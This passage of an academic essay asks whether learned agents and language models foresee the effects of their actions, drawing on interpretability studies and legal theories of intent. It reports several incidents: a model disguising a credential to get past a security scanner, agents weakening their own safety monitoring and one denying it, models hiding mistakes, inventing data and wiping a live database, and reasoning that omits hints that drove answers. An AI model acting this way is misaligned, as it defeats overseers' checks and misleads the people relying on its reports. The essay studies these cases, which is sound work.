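To test how much the network relies on the path channels, the researchers erased the information those channels carried over from earlier steps but let them respond to the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The path channels outnumber the others, which might explain the larger drop, so the researchers also tried erasing random sets of only 37 path channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

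They argue that earlier probes of this kind of network found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. In a test on 10,000 moves, they tried to change the action the agent was about to take. For box movements, changing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and using a probe worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using a probe worked 20.7% of the time. The criticism is fair for the agent's own movements, but for boxes the probes did nearly as well. Bush and colleagues' success in redirecting whole routes would also be hard to explain if their probes had picked up only correlations.

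### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. Its policy network takes in a position and assigns a probability to each legal move, and the full engine uses those probabilities to guide a search through possible continuations. The search applies the rules of chess, which are an exact transition function, so the full engine has an explicit world model, but the policy network on its own does not.

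Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network learned by imitating searches carried out by an earlier version of Leela, so it is not a clean example of model-free learning. It learned to match the conclusions of those searches without seeing the continuations they examined. Any look-ahead inside it is therefore weaker evidence that reward alone can produce prediction than the Sokoban results are.

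Jenner and colleagues studied 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents that third move when it chooses the knight move.

The researchers used an intervention called *activation patching*. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version. Then they ran the network on the original board while replacing the activations for a single square with those from the altered board. If this makes the right move much less likely, that square held information the network used to choose the move. The square where the third move would end, h4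 in the example, had an unusually large effect. On average, patching it in one of the later layers was equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 squares with no special role was equivalent to cutting it from 50% to about 37%.

The network copies information between squares through components called attention heads. One of these often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first, where the network used it to choose that move. The researchers set this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe also predicted with 92% accuracy the square where the third move would end, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights.

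Cruz (2025) extended this work to longer puzzles in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The fifth move had a measurable influence in most types of puzzle he tested, and traces of the seventh were detectable. He also looked at 609 positions in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, so it seems to take both into account.

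How much the network looked ahead varied greatly with the type of position, and different attention heads were active depending on whether the line ended in checkmate. Li and colleagues call this pattern a *local* world model, which a network uses in only some situations. They suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems. Look-ahead in one kind of position is poor evidence of look-ahead in another, so a court would need tests on situations like the one in which the harm occurred.

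The evidence is weakest for the opponent's replies, which the network doesn't choose. Neither study found much direct effect from patching the square of a reply, except where the player's own move used the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in their puzzles were obvious. Cruz could read the replies from the activations, so the network has some information about them, but how it uses that information is less clear. He accepts that he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. But some of the same components handle the third, fifth and seventh moves, which would be odd if the network had only memorised a separate trick for each.

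### Winning moves that the network discards

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that the network got wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined those puzzles and found that the network had often reached the right answer partway through its layers. They fed the activations from each of the 15 layers into the part that normally picks the move, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning line but the network played something else. It solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same standards of difficulty. Nearly half of the 8,648 puzzles ended in checkmate.

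An early layer might find a winning move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on puzzles the network ultimately got wrong. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. They also cut the single connection that carries information back from the third move, using puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move was still the favourite one layer before the end. The right move stopped being the favourite in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead was helping to produce the right answer before the last part of the network overrode it.

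The network mostly discarded bold moves. In 87.3% of the puzzles, the winning line involved giving up material, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers put more weight on keeping its king safe and limiting the opponent's threats, which is sensible in most games. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

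They conclude that a learned preference for safety had overridden the solutions. That is probably right, but the intervention had other effects. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it also led the network to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and it caused 129 new mistakes. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer.

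The training objective did not cause the problem. When the researchers ran Leela's search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search effort went to the winning move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move.

Leela's network has a *value head*, which estimates the chances of winning from a given position. In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, it rated the position after the right move more highly than the position after the move the network chose. Getting these two ratings requires giving the network each resulting position as input, so the figure indicates what the network can recognise once it is given the result of a move. The evidence about whether it foresees that result when choosing a move comes from the earlier layers.

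An override of this kind does not rule out foresight in the legal sense. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant foresaw the result, not that the foresight influenced what he did. Under *Stephenson*, a defendant who recognized a risk and then put it out of his mind is still reckless. The override matters more for proof, because jurors often infer that a defendant can't have foreseen the result if he didn't act to avoid it. That inference would have been wrong about Leela in thousands of puzzles.

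### Side effects and chance

The Sokoban experiments come closest to what a court would need. Before the agent moves, its network holds information about which way a particular box will go, and changing that information usually changes the route. Fodor's theory requires a state that represents the coming event and that later steps depend on. The path channels, which hold this information, fit that description well. They also provide evidence that the information was present before the move, which a record of the agent's choices could not provide.

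All five studies looked for events that bear on winning. Bush and colleagues chose their two facts because a planner would find them useful. A box reaching its target is the agent's goal, and pushing it there is the means. In chess, checkmate is the goal and the sacrificed knight is the means. The findings are therefore more relevant to direct intention than to oblique intent, which concerns consequences that are neither the goal nor a means to it.

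A network can also represent a planned route without representing what will happen along it. Suppose the delivery robot's network had path channels. A probe might then reveal that the robot is about to drive through the spot where the crate stands. The investigator knows what happens when a heavy machine hits a crate, but the network might contain nothing about it. The Sokoban network does contain the rule that walking into a box moves it, because no agent could solve a level otherwise. The delivery robot's job doesn't require an equivalent rule about glass, and the proofs about side effects don't guarantee that the network would learn one.

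An experimenter could test whether a model-free policy foresees the consequences of its actions by adding glass tiles to Sokoban that shatter when the agent steps on them, without affecting the reward or later moves. After training the agent as usual, she would fit a probe to the network's activations to predict whether each tile will break. High accuracy would not be enough, because the probe might be combining the agent's planned route with the positions of the tiles. She would also need to probe a second network, trained on levels where the tiles never break. If the probe worked just as well on that network, its success would not depend on the network having learned that glass shatters.

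Interventions would be harder to use. If broken glass does not affect the network's score, changing its information about the glass should not alter its route, even if it foresees every breakage. The usual test of whether information matters would therefore miss that foresight. The experimenter could deduct points for broken tiles in some levels, but training on those levels could then create the representation she was looking for.

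None of the experiments measured the probability a network assigned to a particular event. In Sokoban, a push has only one possible result. The numbers in the path channels reflect how strongly the network favours a route, and competition between channels drives them towards all or nothing, so they can't serve as probabilities of an outcome. Leela's policy gives the probability that it will play each move, and its value head forecasts a win, a draw or a loss without identifying any event along the way. The lack of measured probabilities might not rule out oblique intent, because a network that represents a result as simply going to happen comes close to treating it as certain. Recklessness about the worker would require the network to represent a person who usually isn't there, and it could plan a route past the side door in complete detail without doing so.

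## What language models say and compute about the effects of their actions

An investigator can learn what a Sokoban network predicts only by examining its activations. But many language models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can include predictions. Suppose the warehouse manager puts a language model in charge of the robot. At the junction, the model reads a description of both aisles, writes a few lines of reasoning and issues a command. On one trip, it writes that taking the short aisle will crush the crate but save 30 seconds, then sends the robot that way.

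If the forklift driver had written that note, a prosecutor would treat it as an admission that she foresaw the damage. The note may be weaker evidence of foresight when a language model writes it, because the model learned to write such sentences by imitating people.

### Training on text and training on reward

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. In fine-tuning, the model typically writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers of agents also reward the model for completing tasks,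 such as repairing a program.

The reward stage often uses model-free methods, but "model-free" describes the whole training process poorly. Much of the pre-training text is about the consequences of actions. It includes repair manuals, accident reports and records of computer sessions, in which the machine's response follows each typed command. A network that predicts those responses accurately has learned something close to a transition function for the computer. Any world model it has is implicit, because nobody built a separate component for one. Unlike the delivery robot's designers, though, the developers trained the network to predict.

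Pre-training also pushes a network to learn about side effects, which the delivery robot's training did not do. People write about damage such as broken glass, and a network predicts their sentences better if it has learned, for example, that heavy vehicles crush crates. Rewarding the model later for fast deliveries wouldn't necessarily erase that knowledge.

A language model can have learned a general fact about vehicles and crates without foreseeing damage to this crate. Like Duff's motorist at the bend, it might not apply that fact, so an investigator needs evidence of what it computed on that trip.

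### Reasoning that leaves out its causes

The most obvious evidence of what a model foresees is what it writes. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the model's answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, then ask again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

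Reasoning models often don't acknowledge the hints they are given. In a 2025 Anthropic study, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). That paper used a keyword search to look for acknowledgements of the hint, and found them in 87.5% of the models' working (their thinking tokens) but only 28.6% of their answers to the user.

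*Lie to Me* (2026) found larger gaps in individual models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in its working 93.0% of the time but never in its answers, so someone who read only the answers would have concluded that the hints played no part. These figures are also rough because they come from keyword searches. The paper's two other methods of scoring faithfulness gave 69.7% and 82.6%. Their results differed most for hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion.

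*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt a model to reconsider option B and find good reasons for it. Those reasons would help produce the answer, so the written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. The objection is reasonable, although the paper's experiments used fairly small models, with three to eight billion parameters.

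The two sides disagree about what caused an answer. That matters more for motive than for foresight, because a model can foresee an effect without that forecast affecting its choice. Low scores on the hint test therefore don't discredit a forecast that a model has written down, though they do show how easily a model can omit one. If models often fail to mention a hint strong enough to change their answer, they could surely also leave out a side effect that made no difference to their choice.

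Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before.

### Words chosen in advance

A model's activations may contain forecasts that it never writes down. Anthropic researchers found a simple case in 2025 when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, in which a model picks each word as it comes and looks for a rhyme only at the end, from planning, in which it picks "rabbit" first and writes towards it.

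Claude had planned its rhyme. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activation that each respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the features for a word they had chosen, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

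Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that reading a future word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model is planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model needs no plan. To count as planning, they require an internal representation that causes the later word and also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

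Researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model has to pick "an" before it reaches the noun. The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the model with 14 billion weights reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Turning off the features for "accountant" made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying such features by five in failed cases made "an" more likely. With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to fit it.

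*What's the plan?* (2026) obtained more positive results by adding planned words to the activations, which changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. This shows that models can use a plan once they have one, but it is weaker evidence that they form one unaided. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that the location of this information also varies with a model's size and design, so investigators can't assume that two models store a plan in the same place.

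In all these experiments the model anticipates its own next words, much as the Sokoban network anticipates its own route. One of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks comes closer to testing whether a model foresees a consequence. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model must work out that one dog remains to choose between "is" and "are". Features for the answer were often active before the verb, particularly when the answer was small. A language model can therefore compute the outcome of an event and use it before writing about it.

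The smaller Qwen models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result, and still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". An agent at the junction might likewise say correctly, when asked, that trucks crush crates, but not use that knowledge to choose an aisle. To test this, an investigator could look for features that represent broken glass just before the agent issues its command, on trips when it writes nothing about the crate. She could then announce a penalty for breakages and check whether suppressing those features sends the robot back down the short aisle.

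### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

A model with a long record of correct forecasts may still forecast poorly in new circumstances. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The network had the same general design as a language model, with positions in place of words. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, including in solar systems it had never seen.

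The planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's, including one with the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple predictor given the true masses, positions and speeds passed the same test every time.

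The researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they had a network reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board for the task it was trained on and kept the rest less accurately.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design for its failure with gravity. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit an ellipse to the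 planet's whole past path, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. When they let it see only the last few positions, it computed forces instead.

Their result shows that a network trained on prediction can learn the underlying law. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for, and they used a simpler set of orbits around a fixed sun. Language model developers lack that kind of knowledge about most of what a model should learn.

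Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Such models can state Newton's law when asked, so they probably failed because they didn't recognise that it applied.

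Foresight doesn't require a correct theory, since Kepler could foresee where Mars would be without knowing Newton's law. The orbit experiment matters instead for whether good forecasts in familiar conditions are evidence of foresight in unfamiliar ones. If the manager swaps the glass for sealed drums of solvent, an agent's record with crates is weak evidence that it foresaw the leak.

### Standards for a belief

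A language model could also write a forecast that doesn't reflect any internal belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief, and a representation can meet each one to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be right about most matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. *Coherence* requires it to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased, so a model that represents "the crate will break" as true should represent "the crate will stay whole" as false. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. *Use* requires the representation to guide what the model writes, as a belief would.

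The first requirement is easy to satisfy by accident. An earlier study trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and they did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". In previous work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested those probes on sentences containing "not". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from above 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had detected something other than truth.

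Some of the requirements fit foresight better than others. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity for researchers' convenience, and a court would have no reason to acquit an agent just because it represents glass and solvent differently. Accuracy is a sensible test for identifying a representation, but a false forecast can also count as foresight. Use is the most relevant requirement, although it may not be observable until the side effect begins to matter.

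Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might track the truth because that helps it predict text. They are responding to sceptics such as Murray Shanahan, whom they quote as arguing that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce.

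This reply shows only that language models could have beliefs. A sceptic can still argue that a particular forecast is just a habit of style. People who write about forklifts often add that something might get damaged, and a model trained on their text could add it too, whichever aisle it was about to take. Experiments can test this. If the model forecasts a breakage just as often when the description says the aisle is empty, the forecast is a stock phrase. If it forecasts one only when there is something to break, and takes the long aisle once breakages carry a penalty, a habit of style is an unlikely explanation.

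In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that a language model's behaviour could reveal its beliefs, because language models did not plan far ahead or act on the world. Developers now run these models as agents that work for hours on real computers, so testing their beliefs through behaviour is practical.

### A purpose stated during the act

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was working on a problem during limited internal use. It noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to obtain them, although they were private. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would miss it. According to OpenAI, the model wrote explicitly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was taking these steps to get around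 the scanner.

This is strong evidence of an expectation, because the model's conduct supports what it wrote. Disguising the credential made sense only if the scanner would otherwise catch it. The stated result was also the model's means to an end, so the case resembles direct intention. OpenAI doesn't report that the model wrote anything about its chance of success or about further effects, such as harm to the people whose solutions it wanted.

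OpenAI reports no later explanation from the model, and one would have been much weaker evidence. A model asked afterwards why it disguised the credential could read the record of its own actions and infer a motive, as any outsider could. Anthropic's 2025 study includes a clear example of an invented account. Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to do addition and to explain it separately. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the total while separately working out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

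Later statements can also be false. In a separate case from October 2026, agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring and one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports further cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. A false denial doesn't prove that the agent foresaw the result when it acted, since a person might also lie about an accident.

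### Reading a written forecast

A forecast written before the act has an advantage over anything a probe could find, because the network can use it at every later step. The network processes the text so far each time it produces a token. Whether or not the forecast reflects an earlier hidden calculation, it was available in time to affect the choice, as the latent view of awareness requires.

An agent may lose track of a warning it wrote hours earlier, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. An investigator can check by rerunning the session from just before the act, with the warning deleted or altered and a penalty for the damage in place. If this changes the agent's choice, the agent was still using the warning.

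A model's written prediction may cover some effects of an action and miss others. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* records a software engineer's account of how an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wiped his live database in 2026. He had asked for sample data for testing. The model reportedly ran some tests and then cleaned up by emptying a table of users, but the project's test settings pointed to the live database. If the model had written beforehand that this step would delete the test data, it would have foreseen a deletion but not the loss of real users' records. If it had instead written that the database address looked like a live one and carried on, that would be evidence that it was aware of a risk.

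A language model's written forecasts are least helpful for judging how likely it considers an outcome. "Will crush" sounds like certainty and "might hit someone" like a risk, but a model may pick such words because they are common. If it predicts a breakage in 60 of 100 reruns of the same trip, the 60 measures how often it writes that forecast, not how likely it considers the breakage. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can't elicit honest probabilities from a language model by offering it bets, since it can't collect the money. For an agent that works for points, a better measure would be to raise an announced penalty until the agent changes aisles.

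The best written evidence of foresight is a specific, unprompted forecast that the agent made before acting and that matches what it does when the result matters. The lack of a forecast on a trip usually doesn't show whether the agent foresaw the result. It may have computed the result without writing it down, as the Qwen models did with the dogs, or the developer may have kept only the final answer. The exception is when the complete written reasoning survives and tests show that the model can predict this kind of damage only by writing out the steps. In that case, if it wrote no such steps on a trip, it probably didn't foresee the damage.

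## Definitions of intent and recklessness applied to learning agents

In November 2014, a group of artists set up a program to make one random purchase a week on a hidden online market, with a budget of $100 in Bitcoin. It bought ten ecstasy pills, among other items, and the artists exhibited them in Zurich. Swiss prosecutors seized the pills and the program, but three months later they dropped the case against the artists and returned the program. Lagioia and Sartor (2020), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, use the episode to ask whether a machine can meet the mental requirements of a crime. Because this program chose its purchases at random, it makes no sense to say that it intended to buy drugs.

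The prosecutors threatened to charge the artists, not the program. AI systems are not legal persons, so criminal courts do not try them. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) reports that neither the EU nor most national legal systems had adapted criminal liability to AI.

### Why a machine's foresight could still matter

Some conduct is criminal only because of its purpose. American law defines spoofing, a way of misleading financial markets, as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Honest traders also cancel orders, but they don't place them with that intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, warns that such laws are hard to enforce against a trading program's owner without a definition of intent that applies to programs.

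Lawmakers could also impose duties on AI systems directly. Lagioia and Sartor point out that a system could have criminal duties without gaining any rights. In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) propose relying on deterrence instead of blame in cases such as a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They argue that a machine that weighs legal penalties when choosing its actions can be deterred even if it can't meaningfully be blamed.

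Whether deterrence works depends on what the machine can predict. A fine for broken glass would change the forecasting robot's next trip, but the Q-learning robot would have to pay the fine many times before its behavior changed. The devaluation test described earlier in effect tests whether a threat can deter an agent before it does any harm.

### Ashton's conditions

Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, is capable of observing or inferring the result, can foreseeably cause it by the agent's own estimate, and aims at it. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

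The forecasting robot meets all four conditions for directly intending a quick delivery. It doesn't aim to crush the crate, so it doesn't directly intend the damage. A clause in Ashton's 2021 version would change this answer, because it also counts an agent as aiming at a result if the agent estimated that another action was less likely to cause it. The long aisle spares the crate, so the clause would count the damage as an aim, even though it is a side effect. Ashton later replaced the clause with a test of whether the agent would have acted differently if its action could not have produced the result.

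For side effects, Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) offers a formula. An agent that intends one result also obliquely intends a side effect if either of these is true:

P(side effect | action) > C

P(side effect | action, and the intended result occurs) > C

The probabilities are the agent's own, and C is a threshold between 0 and 1. Ashton includes the second line to cover cases like a man who plants a bomb on his own plane for the insurance, when the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but if he gets what he wants, they will certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The Law Commission has proposed similar wording, although Nedrick's direction to juries contains nothing like it.

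The crate breaks on 99% of trips whether or not the parcel arrives. A robot that knows this obliquely intends the damage if the threshold C is 0.95, but not if C is 0.995. A court using the formula would have to choose a value for C, which English judges have avoided doing. The risk to the worker is 0.001, far below any plausible threshold.

The forecasting robot has the probability this formula needs, and so does the robot with a successor representation, whose table includes the entry 0.99 for a crushed crate. The Q-learning robot has only its action values, 8 and 5. Entering zero as its probability of breakage would be wrong, because zero is a forecast that the crate will survive, and this robot has made no forecast. The formula therefore gives no answer for it. Ashton argues that an agent must be able to predict the results of its actions with its own causal model, among other capacities,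 before anyone can judge its intent, and notes that model-free agents may make no explicit prediction of this kind.

Ashton doesn't give a formula for recklessness, and one would be harder to write. The agent must hold some probability of harm, but somebody else has to decide whether the risk was reasonable. Ashton points out that no single level of risk would work as a threshold, because a small chance of a death matters far more than the same chance of a broken window. A robot that gave the worker a probability of only 0.001 could satisfy the awareness part of the test in *R v G*, which a robot with no estimate could not do.

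### Intention as a difference the action makes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from an agent's *epistemic state*, which consists of the probabilities it gives to different ways the world might work and the value it places on each complete outcome. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would not have taken the action if the action had made no difference to that result.

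The robot prefers the short aisle, worth 8, to the long one, worth 5. Suppose the parcel would arrive just as early by either aisle. The long aisle would then also be worth 8, and the robot would no longer prefer the short one. It therefore intends the early arrival. Now suppose instead that the crate would break whichever aisle the robot took. The long aisle would still be worth 5 and the robot would still prefer the short one, so it does not intend the breakage. By the same reasoning, it does not intend the worker's injury.

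This calculation requires a value for an impossible event, a 50-second trip that takes 20 seconds. Ashton raises the same difficulty about the bomber, who would need a value for an insurance payment without an explosion. The warehouse robot's designers could calculate the missing value from the reward formula, but the robot's own table has no entry for it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a *degree of blameworthiness*, which doesn't depend on what the agent was aiming at:

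degree = ( P(result | action) − P(result | alternative) ) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Whoever is judging the agent has to choose N. The larger N is, the less the agent is excused by the points it would lose by taking the alternative. The long aisle would lose the robot an extra 3 points. If N is 30, the robot's degree of blameworthiness is 0.99 × 27/30 = 0.891 for the crate and 0.001 × 27/30 = 0.0009 for the worker. Neither figure includes how bad the result is, so a court would have to weigh the injury separately.

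These probabilities are again the ones the agent assigned before it acted, so a robot that gave the worker's injury a probability of zero would bear no blame for it. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner excuse such an agent only if its beliefs were reasonable, which adds an outside standard like the one the law uses for negligence.

### Testing intention through behaviour

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition, an agent can intend something it has no power over. For example, a video recommender might score best when a user falls asleep with the app running, and the definition implies that it intends this even though it can't send anyone to sleep. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects this fault. It counts as intended only the results that the agent believes it can influence.

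They deliberately leave out side effects. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Since Bob's foresight doesn't affect this result, finding that the delivery robot did not intend the breakage, in this sense, leaves open whether it foresaw it.

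Researchers can rarely read an AI system's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. An experimenter guarantees a result in advance and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, bringing about that result was part of its reason for acting. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their belief-based definition if the agent adapts perfectly to every change and changes its policy only for good reason.

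They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

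Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance. But the test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous, but the test, applied naively, implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

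A robot that acts from a frozen table of learned values keeps taking the short aisle even if somebody guarantees that the long one will be just as quick. By the behavioural test, it doesn't even intend to save time. If engineers retrain it, the values for the two aisles become equal and its preference disappears. But that result depends on the training algorithm as well as the policy, so it isn't evidence of what the robot represented on the earlier trip.

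### Whether a frozen policy can be disappointed

Ashton and Franklin argue that an agent can have intentions without a model. They compare model-free policies to the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists call System 1, and point out that people act intentionally out of habit. The reward gives the agent something like a desire, and training makes an action more likely because it led to reward. They admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, since the agent doesn't know whether its action can cause the result.

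Ashton and Franklin therefore turn to another of Duff's tests, under which an agent intends an effect if, at the time she acts, she would consider the action a failure without it. For agents with a value function, they suggest a test of aim "based on disappointment". They don't say how to calculate disappointment, but the error in Q-learning is a natural candidate.

At the junction, the robot's value for the short aisle is 8. On a normal trip, it reaches the midpoint with a reward of −1 and a remaining value of 9, so the error is −1 + 9 − 8 = 0. Suppose a fallen shelf blocks the aisle and the robot must turn back, so being at the midpoint is worth only 2. The error is now −1 + 2 − 8 = −7. This negative error resembles disappointment and fits the idea that the robot was aiming at a delivery.

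A frozen robot doesn't calculate this number, because it has stopped learning. An engineer could calculate it, provided the value function still exists, which it may not if training was by a policy-gradient method. The number also appears only after the robot has acted, whereas Duff's test concerns the agent's view at the time. Ashton and Franklin could reply that the stored 8 was there all along and already amounted to an expectation. That is a fair answer, but what the robot expected was 8 points. (Davidson would not call the error surprise, since the robot has no idea that it was wrong.)

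The test cannot show whether an agent foresaw a side effect. The error is 0 whether or not the crate survives, so a robot that was certain the glass would break and one with no information about the glass would both show no disappointment. The same is true of people. The man who bombs his plane for the insurance might be delighted if the passengers survived, even though he foresaw their deaths.

### Counting the training environment as part of the agent

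Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. This makes sense for an agent's aims. The robot takes the short aisle because doing so earned more reward in training, so an investigator who wants to know what the policy is for should look at what training rewarded.

The argument doesn't work for the glass, because the breakages never affected the reward and so are not part of why the robot takes that aisle. A bolder version would treat the training simulator as the model that the robot lacks, so that the robot and simulator together contain the forecast of 99% breakage. That would mean every policy trained there foresees everything in the simulator, however little it has learned, whereas a court would not convict a forklift driver because her employer owned a safety manual she had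 never seen.

Ashton and Franklin's argument thus supports attributing aims to model-free agents, but not oblique intent or recklessness. They don't claim otherwise, and they accept that such agents "have no idea about the consequences of their actions". That is too strong as a general statement, because the Sokoban network had learned to predict where boxes would go. If a network has learned to predict a result, an investigator can apply the ordinary definitions to that prediction without the simulator.

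### Awareness as projection

Lagioia and Sartor divide awareness into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending the current situation and projecting what will happen next. They argue that some AI systems can do all three. Their examples include Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which searched through possible moves and replies, and software agents designed with separate stores of beliefs, goals and plans. Designers gave both an explicit means of looking ahead. A model-free robot with a camera can perceive the crate, and its network may classify it correctly, but whether the robot projects anything is disputed.

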